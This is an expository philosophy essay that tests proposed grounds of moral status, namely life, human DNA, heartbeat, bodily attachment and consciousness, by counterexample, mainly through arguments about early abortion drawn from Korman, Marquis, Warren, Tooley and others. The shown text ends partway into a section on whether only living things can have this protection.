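# Testing proposed grounds of moral status by counterexample: life, human DNA, heartbeat, bodily attachment and consciousness

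## What moral status is, and what it means for something to ground it

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Almost everyone agrees that ordinary adult humans have moral status and that stones do not. Philosophers disagree about many cases in between, including embryos, animals and people who have permanently lost consciousness. They also disagree about which feature of a being gives it moral status. Candidates include life, human DNA, a heartbeat, a body unattached to anyone else's, and consciousness. One common way to test a candidate is to state the general principle behind it and then look for a counterexample, a clear case in which the principle gives the wrong answer.

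Much of this testing takes place in the ethics of abortion, where people disagree. *What the data says about abortion in the U.S.* (Diamant, Leppert and Mohamed, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey in which 60% of American adults said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 38% said it should be illegal in all or most. Those answers are about the law, and a person can think abortion is wrong without wanting to ban it. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 82% accepted or leaned towards the view that first-trimester abortions are generally morally permissible, and 13% towards the view that they are impermissible, according to a note later added to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Abortion* (2016). Neither survey measures how good the arguments are, and people on the same side often hold their view for incompatible reasons.

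### Moral status and full moral status

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum give a standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. An entity has moral status exactly when it matters morally for its own sake, even if only a little. Others then have moral reasons, for its sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others.

The words "for its own sake" are important because destroying a thing can be wrong without wronging the thing itself. Someone who destroys a beautiful painting may well do wrong, but as David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum (2021) point out in the chapter *Moral Status*, she wrongs the people with a claim on the painting, not the canvas. By contrast, they imagine someone beating a bird to death for no reason. The beating seems wrong even though the bird has no owner and nobody else will ever find out. Since no human being's property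 or feelings can explain this, they conclude that the bird itself must have moral status.

They then tie moral status to interests, and interests to sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences. On their view, a plant cannot have moral status. This is a theory about who has moral status, and some environmental philosophers reject it because they think every living thing has a good of its own that deserves consideration. The definition alone leaves open who has moral status, as it must if we are to test "being alive" fairly.

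Many philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. In Jaworska and Tannenbaum's example, a fingernail has none, so nobody needs a reason to cut it off and throw it away. A dog plausibly has some. On one account, we have strong reasons not to kill a dog, but a fairly wide range of circumstances can override them. An ordinary adult human has full moral status, the highest degree.

The main part of full moral status is a very stringent presumption against interfering with the being, which covers killing it, experimenting on it and making it suffer. Some writers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. The presumption is so stringent that one may not kill a being with full status to save another such being, or even several, and any pleasure a killer might get from the act does not count in its favour at all. Perhaps the lives of a very large number of people could override the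 presumption, but there would still be reason to regret what one had to do. Everyone who has full status has it equally. On the usual understanding, the reason not to kill a man of ninety is just as strong as the reason not to kill a woman of twenty, even though he would lose fewer years of life.

Kant and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan did not accept that moral status comes in degrees. For them, to have moral status is to have these protections, so the word "full" adds nothing, but the question of who has the protections stays the same.

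Writers often use "person" to mean a being with full moral status, but the word can also mean a member of the human species. *The Ethics of Abortion* (Harman 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a familiar argument affected by this ambiguity: a fetus is a person, all persons have a right to life, and therefore a fetus has a right to life. The first premise is obvious if "person" means a member of the human species, and the second is obvious if it means a being with full moral status, but on either reading the other premise is controversial. The argument seems easy only if the reader switches between the two meanings. The phrase "full moral status" is clumsier than "person" but avoids this ambiguity.

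### Grounds, sufficient conditions and necessary conditions

A ground of moral status is the feature that explains why a being has it. Many features accompany full moral status without explaining it. Nearly every adult human has fingerprints, for instance, but killing someone born without them would be just as wrong. The recent paper *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that if an entity matters morally, something about it must explain why, so the feature has to be morally significant in its own right. A theory can therefore identify exactly the right beings without identifying the ground of their status. Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe that for most proposed grounds, the literature never addresses why that feature should matter. The long discussions concern sophisticated capacities, above all autonomy (the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning), and simpler ones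 such as sentience.

Philosophers usually state proposed grounds of moral status as sufficient or necessary conditions. A sufficient condition is enough by itself. Being a grandmother is sufficient for being a mother, though many mothers have no grandchildren. A necessary condition must be met, but meeting it may not be enough. A petrol car needs fuel to run, but it will not start with a flat battery even if the tank is full.

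In the case of killing, a feature is sufficient if killing anything that has it is seriously wrong, and necessary if killing is seriously wrong only when the victim has it. Someone who says "what matters is consciousness" might mean either, and the two claims need different evidence. DeGrazia and Millum's treatment of personhood shows how a feature can be sufficient without being necessary. They define a person, roughly following John Locke, as a being that can reason and is aware of itself as lasting through time. They take it as axiomatic that every person has moral status, so personhood is sufficient. But newborn babies, who are not persons in this sense, surely have moral status, so personhood is not necessary.

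A condition can be sufficient for something without being its ground. For example, killing any current head of state would be seriously wrong, absent some special justification, but the victim's office is no part of what makes it wrong.

### Emm and Taylor

These claims are easier to test against a concrete case. In "The Ethics of Abortion", a chapter of Daniel Korman's open-access introduction to philosophy, *Learning from Arguments* (2022), Taylor discovers that she is pregnant with Emm, a six-week-old embryo. She became pregnant from consensual, casual sex when her partner's condom broke. She did not want to conceive, but both knew that condoms sometimes break. Taylor and Emm are healthy, and the pregnancy does not threaten Taylor's life. It would still be a huge physical, emotional and financial burden on her, and she decides to have an abortion.

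Korman chose the case because it is typical and because people disagree about it. He writes that many abortions take place within the first eight weeks and that about half involve failed contraception. The official figures that Diamant and colleagues report do not give a separate share for the first eight weeks, but they also show that most abortions are early. In 2022, 93% took place at or before 13 weeks in the parts of the United States that supplied the data. The case also excludes rape, danger to the mother and fatal illness in the embryo, which each raise separate questions.

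Emm's age can be counted in two ways. Doctors count from the first day of the woman's last menstrual period, since the exact date of conception is usually unknown. Arcangela Balest's *Gestational Age*, a reference article for clinicians, distinguishes this gestational age from embryologic age, which runs from conception and is typically two weeks less. MedlinePlus' *Fetal development* explains that a woman is therefore not yet pregnant in "weeks 1 and 2 of pregnancy". Korman counts Emm's six weeks from conception, so a doctor would call Taylor eight weeks pregnant.

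The two counts are easy to confuse in public debate. Science News' *5 misunderstandings of pregnancy biology that cloud the abortion debate* explains that a "six-week" abortion ban uses the doctors' count, so it begins four weeks after fertilization. Emm is already two weeks past that point, which is a long time at this stage. According to MedlinePlus, the first regular heartbeat comes in weeks 6 to 7 by the doctors' count. In week 8, Emm's week, the hands and feet look like little paddles and the brain is still growing. Korman's passing remark that Emm does not even have a brain is therefore too strong, but correcting it does not undermine his point that she has no desires. Emm is still an embryo, since the term "fetus" applies only from the end of week 10.

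Korman wrote each core chapter of the book as a sustained argument for a controversial thesis, to show beginners how philosophical argument works. The speaker in the abortion chapter rejects several popular arguments on both sides, then defends the view that abortion is immoral in typical cases, while holding that it should be legal. A notice at the start of the chapter warns that Korman does not necessarily endorse these views, that the arguments are not original to him, and that chapters may contradict one another. The web version is David Sanson's adaptation for his own teaching, so some of the wording may be his. On the title page of Korman and Sanson's *Learning from Arguments*, Sanson calls this version "hacked up" and "currently unstable".

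### Why the test asks about killing, and about serious wrongness

Moral status matters for much besides killing. The tests concentrate on killing partly because abortion is a killing, partly because protection against being killed is central to full moral status, and partly because people find killings easier to judge than moral status itself. Few people have a settled opinion about a hedgehog's degree of moral status, but they can say at once whether killing a hedgehog is as bad as killing a neighbour. Their answer is only indirect evidence of the hedgehog's status, because other things, such as a parent's special duty to her own child, also affect how wrong a killing is.

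The word "wrong" also needs to be more precise. Shoplifting a pack of gum is wrong, as Korman notes, and someone who defends Taylor's decision might grant that ending Emm's life is wrong in a similarly minor way. An opponent of abortion could then say that the two of them agree, even though they clearly disagree. Korman therefore asks whether the abortion is *seriously* immoral, meaning about as immoral as killing a typical human adult.

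This standard makes counterexamples more effective. If the claim is that killing any animal is wrong, the example of a mosquito won't persuade someone who feels slightly reluctant to swat one. But nearly everyone would find the example a real difficulty for the claim that killing any animal is about as bad as killing an adult human. The stricter standard doesn't test for lesser wrongs, however. Killing a creature may be somewhat wrong even if it isn't seriously wrong, and the creature may still have some moral status.

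The definition needs one more qualification, because killing an ordinary adult is not always wrong. One may sometimes have to kill an attacker to save one's own life. Harman says that killing an adult is wrong *unless justified*, and Korman speaks of overriding factors, circumstances that could justify killing even a normal human adult. "Seriously wrong" therefore means about as wrong as killing an ordinary adult without such a justification. Otherwise, every case of self-defence would count against every theory of why killing is wrong.

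### The common view of who has full moral status

Philosophers usually test theories of moral status against a set of convictions that Jaworska and Tannenbaum call the commonsense view. On this view, all conscious human beings have full moral status, including infants and people with cognitive impairments, even severe ones. Most animals have a lower status or none. Jaworska and Tannenbaum report that non-philosophers accept this view in principle, if not always in practice. People have routinely denied full status to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the disabled, and it has become rare to do so openly on principle only in recent times.

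The view is hard to justify. A theory that requires reasoning or self-awareness excludes infants, while one that requires only the capacity to feel pleasure or pain includes them along with most animals. Jaworska and Tannenbaum judge that no existing account has fully met this challenge, and some philosophers have responded by giving up part of the common view. Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that infants have no right to life because they have no conception of themselves as lasting through time. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* instead argues that nobody can coherently hold both that all persons are moral equals and that persons rank far above other animals. Most writers would sooner doubt a theory than accept Tooley's conclusion about infants, so they often use a healthy newborn as a test case.

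Common-sense views differ on the moral status of some beings. Jaworska and Tannenbaum list human fetuses, sophisticated animals such as great apes, and humans incapable of consciousness, including patients in a persistent vegetative state and anencephalic babies, who are born without the higher brain. Embryos like Emm belong with the fetuses. Someone who rejects a principle because it gives the "wrong" answer about one of these beings will persuade only people who already share that answer.

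## How a counterexample refutes a principle about killing

People who give a reason for or against abortion usually leave out a premise. Suppose someone argues that killing Emm is seriously wrong because Emm is alive. Emm is alive, but the speaker hasn't explained what that has to do with the wrongness of killing. In *Following All The Facts About Abortion*, Nobis compares arguments like this with a standard example from logic, "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal." That inference relies on the unstated premise that all men are mortal. The argument about Emm relies on the unstated premise that killing anything alive is seriously wrong.

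Both sides of the abortion debate tend to leave their moral principle unstated. Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, pointed out that any good argument about abortion needs both a claim about what fetuses are like and a general moral principle that connects this feature with the wrongness of killing. The claim about fetuses is often plain biology, and people disagree mainly about the principle.

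A critic therefore has to supply the principle, and do so fairly. Coffman's *Finding, Clarifying, and Evaluating Arguments*, a guide for philosophy students, recommends a "Charity Principle" of making the argument as sensible as possible, given what its author actually said. Nobis and Grob (2019), in *Thinking Critically About Abortion*, allow that people who appeal to life may really mean "life with rights", but reply that they should then say so. A charitable critic can refute the literal version first, as long as she then asks what better principle the speaker could have had in mind.

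### The two patterns

Korman sorts the arguments about Emm into two patterns. Someone who thinks the killing is seriously wrong names a feature X that Emm has:

1. Emm has X.
2. It is always seriously wrong to kill something that has X.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

Someone who thinks the killing isn't seriously wrong names a feature Y that Emm lacks:

1. Emm isn't Y.
2. It is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is Y.
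3. So it isn't seriously wrong to kill Emm.

The principle about X makes X a sufficient condition, and the principle about Y makes Y a necessary one. To write both in logical notation, let W(a) mean that killing a is seriously wrong, X(a) that a has feature X, and Y(a) that a has feature Y. ∀a means "for everything a", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

- X is sufficient: ∀a (X(a) → W(a))
- Y is necessary: ∀a (W(a) → Y(a)), which is equivalent to ∀a (¬Y(a) → ¬W(a))

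"If" and "only if" look similar, so it is easy to miss that they state conditionals in opposite directions. Coffman's guide lists "P only if Q" as another way of saying "if P, then Q", whereas "P if Q" means "if Q, then P".

Both patterns are valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. An opponent therefore has to deny a premise, and this is nearly always the principle, since Emm's biology is rarely in dispute. Each principle is a claim about everything there is, so a single exception makes it false.

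### Which cases refute which principles

Cases fall into four groups, depending on whether the victim has the feature and whether killing it is seriously wrong.

| | Killing it is seriously wrong | Killing it is not seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **It has the feature** | Refutes neither principle | Refutes "the feature is sufficient" |
| **It lacks the feature** | Refutes "the feature is necessary" | Refutes neither principle |

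Cases that refute neither principle don't prove much. For example, killing an ordinary adult is seriously wrong, but such an adult has a heartbeat, a sense of humour and two kidneys, so this case fits the claim that any one of these is what matters.

Philosophers were using this method on abortion well before Korman wrote his textbook. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) considered five points at which people say a developing human becomes seriously wrong to kill: conception, the attainment of human form, the ability to move spontaneously, viability and birth. He turned each into a general principle and asked whether anyone could plausibly accept it as basic. He pointed out that if the ability to move is necessary for a right to life, completely paralysed adults have no such right, and that if it is sufficient, all animals and certain machines have one. Tooley allowed that movement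 might be sufficient in combination with some further property, but nobody can assess that suggestion without knowing the property.

A case that shows a feature isn't necessary for a killing to be wrong is easily mistaken for one that shows it isn't sufficient. In an example of Korman's, Guillermo has swallowed a poison that will kill him within hours, and he will be in terrible pain until then. Nadja, who finds him annoying, gives him a lethal injection while he begs her to stop. This seems seriously wrong, although Guillermo had no valuable future to lose. Marquis's theory is that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of such a future, but the principle Korman draws from it is only that this loss is *sufficient* to make a killing seriously wrong. Guillermo doesn't suffer this loss, so his case refutes only the claim that it is necessary. Nadja's act may be wrong for some other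 reason, such as his wish to stay alive.

Some features are supposed to *remove* protection. For example, someone might defend Taylor's decision on the ground that Emm is attached to her body. The principle is that it is seriously wrong to kill something only if it isn't attached to another human. This makes being *un*attached necessary for protection, so a counterexample must be attached and still be plainly wrong to kill. Conjoined twins are an example. If A(a) means that a is attached, the principle is ∀a (A(a) → ¬W(a)), and one being that is both attached and seriously wrong to kill makes it false. An unattached being that it is fine to kill, such as a wasp, is irrelevant, because the principle doesn't imply that everything unattached has protection.

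### The newborn and the rationality principle

A common defence of abortion starts from the fact that embryos can't think:

1. Emm isn't rational.
2. It is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is rational.
3. So it isn't seriously wrong to kill Emm.

By "rational" Korman means capable of conscious self-reflection or of using reason and logic. Emm clearly isn't rational in this sense, so everything depends on the second premise. The case against it is a healthy newborn baby, and the refutation is an argument in its own right:

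1. A healthy newborn isn't rational.
2. If it is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is rational, and a newborn isn't rational, then it isn't seriously wrong to kill a newborn.
3. It *is* seriously wrong to kill a newborn.
4. So it is false that it is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is rational.

The argument's underlying form is modus tollens: if P, then Q; not Q; so not P. Setting out the premises helps because a defender of the principle then has to say which one she rejects. The second only applies her principle to the newborn, so she has to choose between the other two.

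She could reject the first premise by using "rational" more broadly, to cover anything that will come to reason in the normal course of its development. The newborn is then rational, but so is Emm, and the defence of abortion can no longer start from the claim that Emm is not. Or she could reject the third premise and deny that killing a newborn is seriously wrong, as Tooley did, though few have agreed with him.

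Another reply is to agree that killing newborns is wrong but to explain this by something other than the newborn's own status. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, argued that all and only persons have full moral rights, and that the traits most central to being a person are consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness. In a 1982 postscript, she called the charge that her argument would justify infanticide one of the most troubling objections to it. She replied that newborns are very close to being persons, that many people are eager to adopt them, and that most of us would rather pay taxes to support unwanted infants than allow anyone to kill them.

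These are good reasons not to kill a newborn, but they don't seem strong enough. The disappointment of people who hoped to adopt could make the killing wrong, but it is hard to see how it could make it about as bad as killing an adult. Even if nobody could ever adopt the baby or would ever miss her, most people would still think that killing her is seriously wrong. Closeness to personhood is at least a fact about the baby, but Warren compares the protection it gives with that owed to dolphins, whales and chimpanzees, and most people think a newborn is owed more.

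The same newborn refutes the claim that it is seriously wrong to kill something only if it is self-sufficient, since no newborn can survive alone, and neither can some elderly and severely disabled people. It doesn't automatically refute the claim that a victim must be wanted, because most newborns are wanted. Korman therefore imagines a healthy newborn whose parents don't want her and whom nobody else knows about, and an extremely annoying, friendless adult whom everyone hates having around. Killing either would be seriously wrong. Much of the skill in using the method is in adjusting cases this way, to remove the feature under test while keeping the verdict obvious.

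### What makes a case good

A counterexample persuades only if the people who hold the principle accept the verdict. A review of David Boonin's *A Defense of Abortion* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* praises him for trying to defeat the arguments against abortion on grounds that critics of abortion accept.

The newborn meets this standard well. Drawing on published writings and discussions with about two hundred students, Wertheimer (1971) reported in *Understanding the Abortion Argument* that virtually everyone in the dispute agreed about newborns. Some people told him that a day-old infant isn't yet a person, but even they admitted that nobody may kill it for any reason that wouldn't equally justify killing a two-year-old. Wertheimer knew that some societies practise infanticide, but he set them aside because their members weren't taking part in the argument. Tooley joined the argument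 a year later and called this dismissal superficial, so the agreement was never quite complete, though it is still about as wide as agreement in ethics gets.

The same standard explains why Korman recommends a blade of grass over the death penalty as a counterexample to the principle that killing anything alive is seriously wrong. Nobody thinks that mowing a lawn is about as bad as killing an adult. Many people think executions or physician-assisted suicide are acceptable, but many others don't, so a defender of abortion who mentions executions will end up arguing about executions. A defender who uses the grass can also grant that life begins at conception, since that claim no longer counts against her position.

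The death penalty is a poor counterexample for another reason. Those who approve of executing a murderer think his crime makes it permissible, and those who approve of assisted suicide usually point to the patient's consent. A defender of the life principle could say that life protects everything that has it, but that one can forfeit or waive the protection. The principle would then survive more or less intact. Grass has committed no crime and given no consent, so neither forfeiture nor waiver can explain why it is permissible to kill it. A good counterexample should leave the defender with no explanation of the verdict except that the feature under test doesn't give the protection the principle requires.

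Overriding factors can spoil a case in the same way. Korman describes a villain, M'Baku, who will detonate an atomic bomb in a crowded city unless his captive Okoye kills another innocent captive, Shuri. Okoye finds no other way out and kills her. This isn't seriously wrong in the circumstances, and Korman accepts that it refutes any principle on which killing someone like Shuri is always wrong. But the threat to hundreds of thousands of people fully explains the verdict, and no feature that Shuri has or lacks is part of the explanation. The proviso "absent an overriding factor" excludes such cases. Marquis makes the same allowance by writing "prima facie", and Warren by saying in a footnote that even the principle against killing innocent human beings needs qualifications that can safely be ignored.

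Warren concluded that being genetically human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. To show that it isn't necessary, she imagined a space traveller who meets utterly unfamiliar beings and must decide whether they are people or something he may eat. If they reason, communicate and are self-aware, hardly anyone would think he may eat them. To show that it isn't sufficient, she cited living humans who have permanently lost consciousness. This second case is weaker because common-sense views about such patients differ.

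A case can be far-fetched, like that of the space traveller. In his guide, Coffman requires only that the case be coherent, though he admits that coherence is often hard to judge. An ordinary case is usually better when one is available. Tooley argued that physical independence is irrelevant to the right to life. He first imagined a fetus that learns a language in the womb, then offered what he called a less speculative example, conjoined twins who have learned to speak.

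### Why the case is not a comparison

In the *Introduction* to his book, Korman uses worms as a counterexample to the principle that killing anything with a beating heart is wrong. His premises are that the principle, if true, would make it wrong to kill worms, and that killing worms isn't wrong. Neither premise is about embryos, so a person who believes that abortion is murder can consistently accept both and reject the principle. Korman is addressing the fact that people often hear a counterexample as an insult. If a critic brings up grass in a discussion of abortion, for example, a natural response is that an embryo is nothing like a blade of grass.

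An argument by analogy works differently from a counterexample. Korman describes a woman called Jasmine, who locks up con men in her basement and makes her neighbours pay for it at gunpoint. He suggests that since this is wrong, it is also wrong for a government to imprison and tax people, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way. His argument rests entirely on the comparison, so pointing out a relevant difference defeats it. But pointing out a difference between Emm and the grass doesn't save the principle about life from the counterexample, because that principle covers everything alive, including grass. It may still lead to a better argument, since someone who replies "but Emm is *human*" has named a new feature, which suggests a new principle to test.

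### Marquis on why neither side wins

Marquis explained why he thought this sort of testing had produced a standoff. Opponents of abortion need a principle that covers even very early fetuses, so they choose a broad one, such as that it is always wrong to take a human life. Such principles tend to cover too much, and this one seems to protect a culture of human cancer cells. Defenders of abortion need a principle that excludes fetuses, so they choose a narrow one, such as that only persons, or only rational agents, are seriously wrong to kill. Narrow principles tend to cover too little, leaving out infants, young children and some people with severe mental disabilities or illnesses. Each side sees the other's problem clearly but, Marquis adds, finds it easy to believe that the counterexamples to its own principle are temporary difficulties that further work will clear up.

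Both sides then revise their principles. An opponent of abortion may say that it is wrong to kill a human *being*, rather than to take human life. That excludes the cancer cells, but an early fetus no longer obviously qualifies. A defender of abortion may stretch the word "person" to include infants, which Marquis considers just as arbitrary as stretching "human being" to include fetuses.

The terms in the revised principles are ambiguous too, as "person" is in the familiar argument about a fetus's right to life. Warren had raised this objection against opponents of abortion in 1973, and Marquis applied it to her side as well. Anyone who uses "human being" in a biological sense or "person" in a psychological sense has to explain why those traits matter morally. The philosopher Joel Feinberg had tried to explain this for psychological traits by arguing that rights would have no point without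 traits such as plans, emotions and a sense of self. Marquis replied that this is plausible for duties, because a being can't have duties unless it can behave morally, but that we speak of the rights of people who are too ill or disabled to be rational.

He concluded that the principles on both sides are "accidental generalizations" that hold in the usual cases but don't identify what makes killing wrong. If they did, he argued, they would have exceptions only where an even stronger reason outweighed them. He therefore proposed to ask first why it is wrong to kill people like us, and then to ask about fetuses.

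A counterexample is more convincing against a broad principle than a narrow one. If being alive were enough by itself to make killing seriously wrong, killing grass would be seriously wrong too. It isn't, which suggests that life isn't the explanation. But if rationality is one of several independent reasons why killing can be seriously wrong, the wrongness of killing a newborn, who is not yet rational, shows only that there are other reasons. Rationality could still explain why it is wrong to kill an adult.

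## Being alive

The broadest principle that people commonly use against abortion is about life. Korman sets out the argument that relies on it:

1. Emm is alive.
2. It is always seriously wrong to kill something that is alive.
3. So it is seriously wrong to kill Emm.

The first premise is true. Emm is growing, her cells are dividing, and she takes in oxygen and nutrients. Some defenders of abortion deny that embryos are alive. Nobis and Grob also defend abortion, but they consider this denial bad biology and unnecessary. They define abortion as the intentional killing of a fetus to end a pregnancy, and nobody can kill what isn't alive. They suspect people avoid the word "killing" because they assume all killing is wrong, which is roughly the second premise.

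### Grass and bacteria

Korman's example of a blade of grass refutes the second premise. One could quibble that a blade is only a leaf and that a mown lawn grows back. Digging up a weed with its roots avoids this objection because it kills the whole organism.

Bacteria are whole organisms too, and a pot of live yoghurt can contain billions of them. If killing each one were about as bad as killing an adult human, killing them by stirring the yoghurt into a hot curry would be worse than any massacre in history.

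A defender of the principle might reply that killing bacteria is seriously wrong in itself but that we usually have a good enough excuse. That is plausible when a patient takes an antibiotic to save her life. But the cook's wish for a creamier sauce and the gardener's wish for a tidier flower bed would not come close to justifying the killing of an adult.

### Four meanings of "life"

Korman suggests that people may have the argument from life in mind when they say that life begins at conception. "Life" can mean at least four things in this slogan, and the meaning chosen determines whether the slogan is true and whether anything moral follows from it.

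"Being alive" can refer to living tissue. A cheek cell is alive in this sense, and so are eggs and sperm, as Nobis and Grob point out. Life in this sense doesn't begin at conception, because the egg and the sperm were already alive.

On a more natural reading, the slogan means that a new living organism begins when a sperm fertilizes an egg. A defender of abortion can accept this, because it supports only the first premise of the argument. A new mouse also begins at conception, and nobody concludes from this that killing a mouse is about as bad as killing an adult human.

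Someone who says that abortion "ends a human life" probably means the life of a human organism. Grass and bacteria are then no longer counterexamples, but only because the speaker has added a separate feature, being human, to being alive.

Finally, "life" can mean the life that someone leads. In *The End of Life* (1986), the philosopher James Rachels distinguished biological life, which we share with grass, from biographical life, which consists of a person's plans, decisions, activities and relationships. He thought being alive matters to us chiefly because it lets us have a biographical life. A murderer who "takes a life" usually ends both. Emm is biologically alive but hasn't yet begun to lead a life. The argument is invalid if "alive" has the biological sense in the first premise and the biographical sense in the second, and much of its appeal may come from switching between these senses.

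Omelianchuk (2015), in *'Total disability' and the wrongness of killing*, rejects the view that biographical life is what matters, arguing that people have rights it can't explain. We wrong a man if we slander him at his funeral or break a promise we made at his deathbed, and it would be wrong to eat a human being who had lost every ability. Omelianchuk takes this as evidence that human beings have a worth that doesn't depend on what they can do. However, the examples don't support the principle about life. The man at the funeral is biologically dead too, so being alive can't be what makes slandering him wrong.

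### The view that every living thing counts

Some philosophers think even grass matters morally. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and theologian, based his ethics on "reverence for life". In one of his examples, a farmer may mow down a thousand flowers to feed his cattle, but on the way home he shouldn't idly knock the head off a single flower by the roadside. Kenneth Goodpaster argued in *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978) that being alive is what entitles a thing to moral consideration. Plants need light and water, and we can meet or frustrate those needs. He distinguished whether a thing deserves any consideration from how much it deserves.

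The most developed version of the view is in Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986). According to Ned Hettinger's teaching notes, *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, Taylor's central idea is that every organism is directed towards goals, as a plant is when it grows towards the light, so events can be good or bad for it whether or not it feels anything. A bulldozer that crushes a tree's roots harms the tree even though the tree feels no pain. A pile of sand has no good of its own, so nobody can harm it. A car "needs" oil only in the sense that its owner needs the car to run.

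Philosophers who tie moral status to sentience ask why we should care what happens to a plant if the plant doesn't care. Paul Taylor answers that an organism can have a welfare without wants. He seems to be right that drought is bad for an oak. But his critics reject the further claim that this gives anyone a reason to water the oak for its own sake.

The argument about Emm doesn't depend on who is right about oaks. Suppose Schweitzer and Goodpaster are correct, and nobody should destroy a living thing without some reason. Life then gives both Emm and the flowers some moral status. But the farmer's ordinary reason for mowing the meadow would never justify killing a thousand people. So life can be enough to make killing require a reason without being enough to make it seriously wrong.

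Paul Taylor's own position is more radical, because he held that all organisms, including humans, have equal inherent worth. The philosopher Gene Spitler objected that this would make killing a wildflower as bad as killing a human being. Someone who accepted that consequence would also reject the verdict about grass, so the counterexample wouldn't persuade them.

Such a view is hard to live by, because people can't eat, build or travel without killing other organisms. Paul Taylor proposed rules for these conflicts, which Hettinger sets out in *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism*. Under these rules, we may defend ourselves against organisms that threaten our life or health. When we pursue other important aims, we must do as little harm as possible and make amends for it, for instance by planting trees to replace those we cut down. We may never treat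 organisms as mere tools, as ivory hunters do when they kill elephants for piano keys.

Self-defence is compatible with equal worth, since we may defend ourselves against people too. But the rules also allow us to destroy a habitat to build a library, and Hettinger asks whether this fits with the claim that trees and people have equal worth. The two are hard to reconcile, because no one may kill the people living on a site to make room for a library, however many replacements he offers. VanDeVeer (1995) notes in *Interspecific Justice and Intrinsic Value* that several philosophers who start from equality, including Paul Taylor and Tom Regan, reach practical conclusions that often put animals or plants second. If Taylor gave up equal worth, the conflicts would be easier to settle, but he would need some feature other than life to explain why people count for more than trees. That feature would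 be a better candidate than life for what makes killing people seriously wrong.

### Loss of life and loss of abilities

Grass is alive, but killing it isn't seriously wrong, so being alive isn't enough to make killing seriously wrong. In *What makes killing wrong?*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller (2013) go further, claiming that loss of life isn't what makes killing wrong even when the victim is an ordinary adult. In their example, Abe robs Betty and shoots her in the head so that she can't testify against him. The shot kills her and also causes what they call "total disability", the irreversible loss of all her abilities, including thinking and feeling. Before intensive care, nobody could totally disable a person without killing her, so people had little reason to ask which of the two effects made such a shooting wrong.

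To separate the effects, Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller change the story so that Betty survives and is still conscious, but can't control her body, thoughts or experiences. Colours and shapes appear to her at random. She feels neither pleasure nor pain, and she will never recover. They think she is no better off in this state than dead. If they are right, she would lose nothing more of value by dying, and the loss of her abilities fully explains why Abe's original act was wrong. They add that she would be no worse off if she lost consciousness as well, so loss of consciousness isn't the explanation either.

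They support this with an argument from simplicity. Morality already needs a rule against disabling people, because it is wrong to blind or paralyse someone. If that rule also explains why killing is wrong, morality doesn't need a separate basic rule against killing. They also use a version of the grass example. They say the natural explanation of why killing a person is worse than weeding a garden is that people, unlike weeds, can think, decide and feel.

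It follows that killing someone who is already totally disabled isn't wrong in itself. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller apply this to the "dead donor rule", which forbids surgeons to take vital organs from anyone who is still alive. Most donors of vital organs are patients diagnosed as brain-dead. On a ventilator, their bodies can still circulate blood, digest food, heal wounds and even sustain a pregnancy for up to three months. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller conclude that these patients are biologically alive and that surgeons already break the rule without doing anything wrong. These donors are a weaker counterexample than grass, because the law classes them as dead and many people agree.

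Some readers took the article to mean that killing people, or at least disabled people, is acceptable. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller reject both readings in their reply to critics, *Killing versus totally disabling*, because killing almost any human being destroys abilities, and even a profoundly disabled person has valuable abilities to lose.

The published replies supported the conclusion about organs more than the theory behind it. Driver (2013), in *On 'What makes killing wrong?'*, found the case for the theory convincing. DeGrazia (2013), in *On the wrongness of killing*, agreed that medicine should abandon the dead donor rule. McMahan (2013), in *Killing and disabling*, also thought it could be permissible to take organs from a living human body that has irreversibly lost the capacity for consciousness, but argued that the theory gives the wrong reason.

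McMahan first turns the argument from simplicity against the view it was meant to support. Someone can harm a person without disabling him, for example by causing him mild pain for the rest of his life. Morality therefore needs a rule against harming, which would make the rule against disabling unnecessary too.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller hold that disabling someone is worse the more ability it destroys. McMahan's main objection is that this implies killing a person is less wrong the more disabled he already is, which very few people would accept. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller had anticipated the problem and suggested several answers, including that everyone whose abilities pass a low threshold has the same value. McMahan replies that the equal value of persons, rather than the loss of abilities, would then explain why killing them is wrong. The threshold would also make killing an animal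 as bad as killing a person, unless it arbitrarily favoured humans.

Killing usually does many kinds of harm, and Bevins (2013), in *Dependent relational animals*, sees no reason why only one of them should make it wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller concede that if the damaged Betty felt pleasure, it could be wrong to kill her even though she had no abilities left. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that disability is the only bad thing about death.

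These objections weaken the claim that loss of ability explains everything, but they don't support the claim that loss of life does. A life full of pleasure, or a person with equal worth, is more than a living organism. Omelianchuk comes closer to defending Betty's life itself. He suggests that being a person may be part of a human being's nature, so that Betty remains a person as long as she exists, even if she can no longer express it. He compares two patients in identical comas, only one of whom has doctors who can reverse it. It would be odd if only that patient were a person, and odder still if the other became one by being flown to the same hospital. This is a good reason not to make personhood depend on what someone can do at the moment. It is less clearly a reason to think that Betty, whom no treatment could help, has kept something that matters. In any case, Omelianchuk's proposal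 protects her as a human being, so it would not protect a weed.

### Whether only living things count

Life could still be necessary for this kind of protection, even if it isn't sufficient. Only living things can be killed, so it is trivially true that killing is seriously wrong only if the victim is alive. The useful question is whether it could be about as wrong to *destroy* something that isn't alive.

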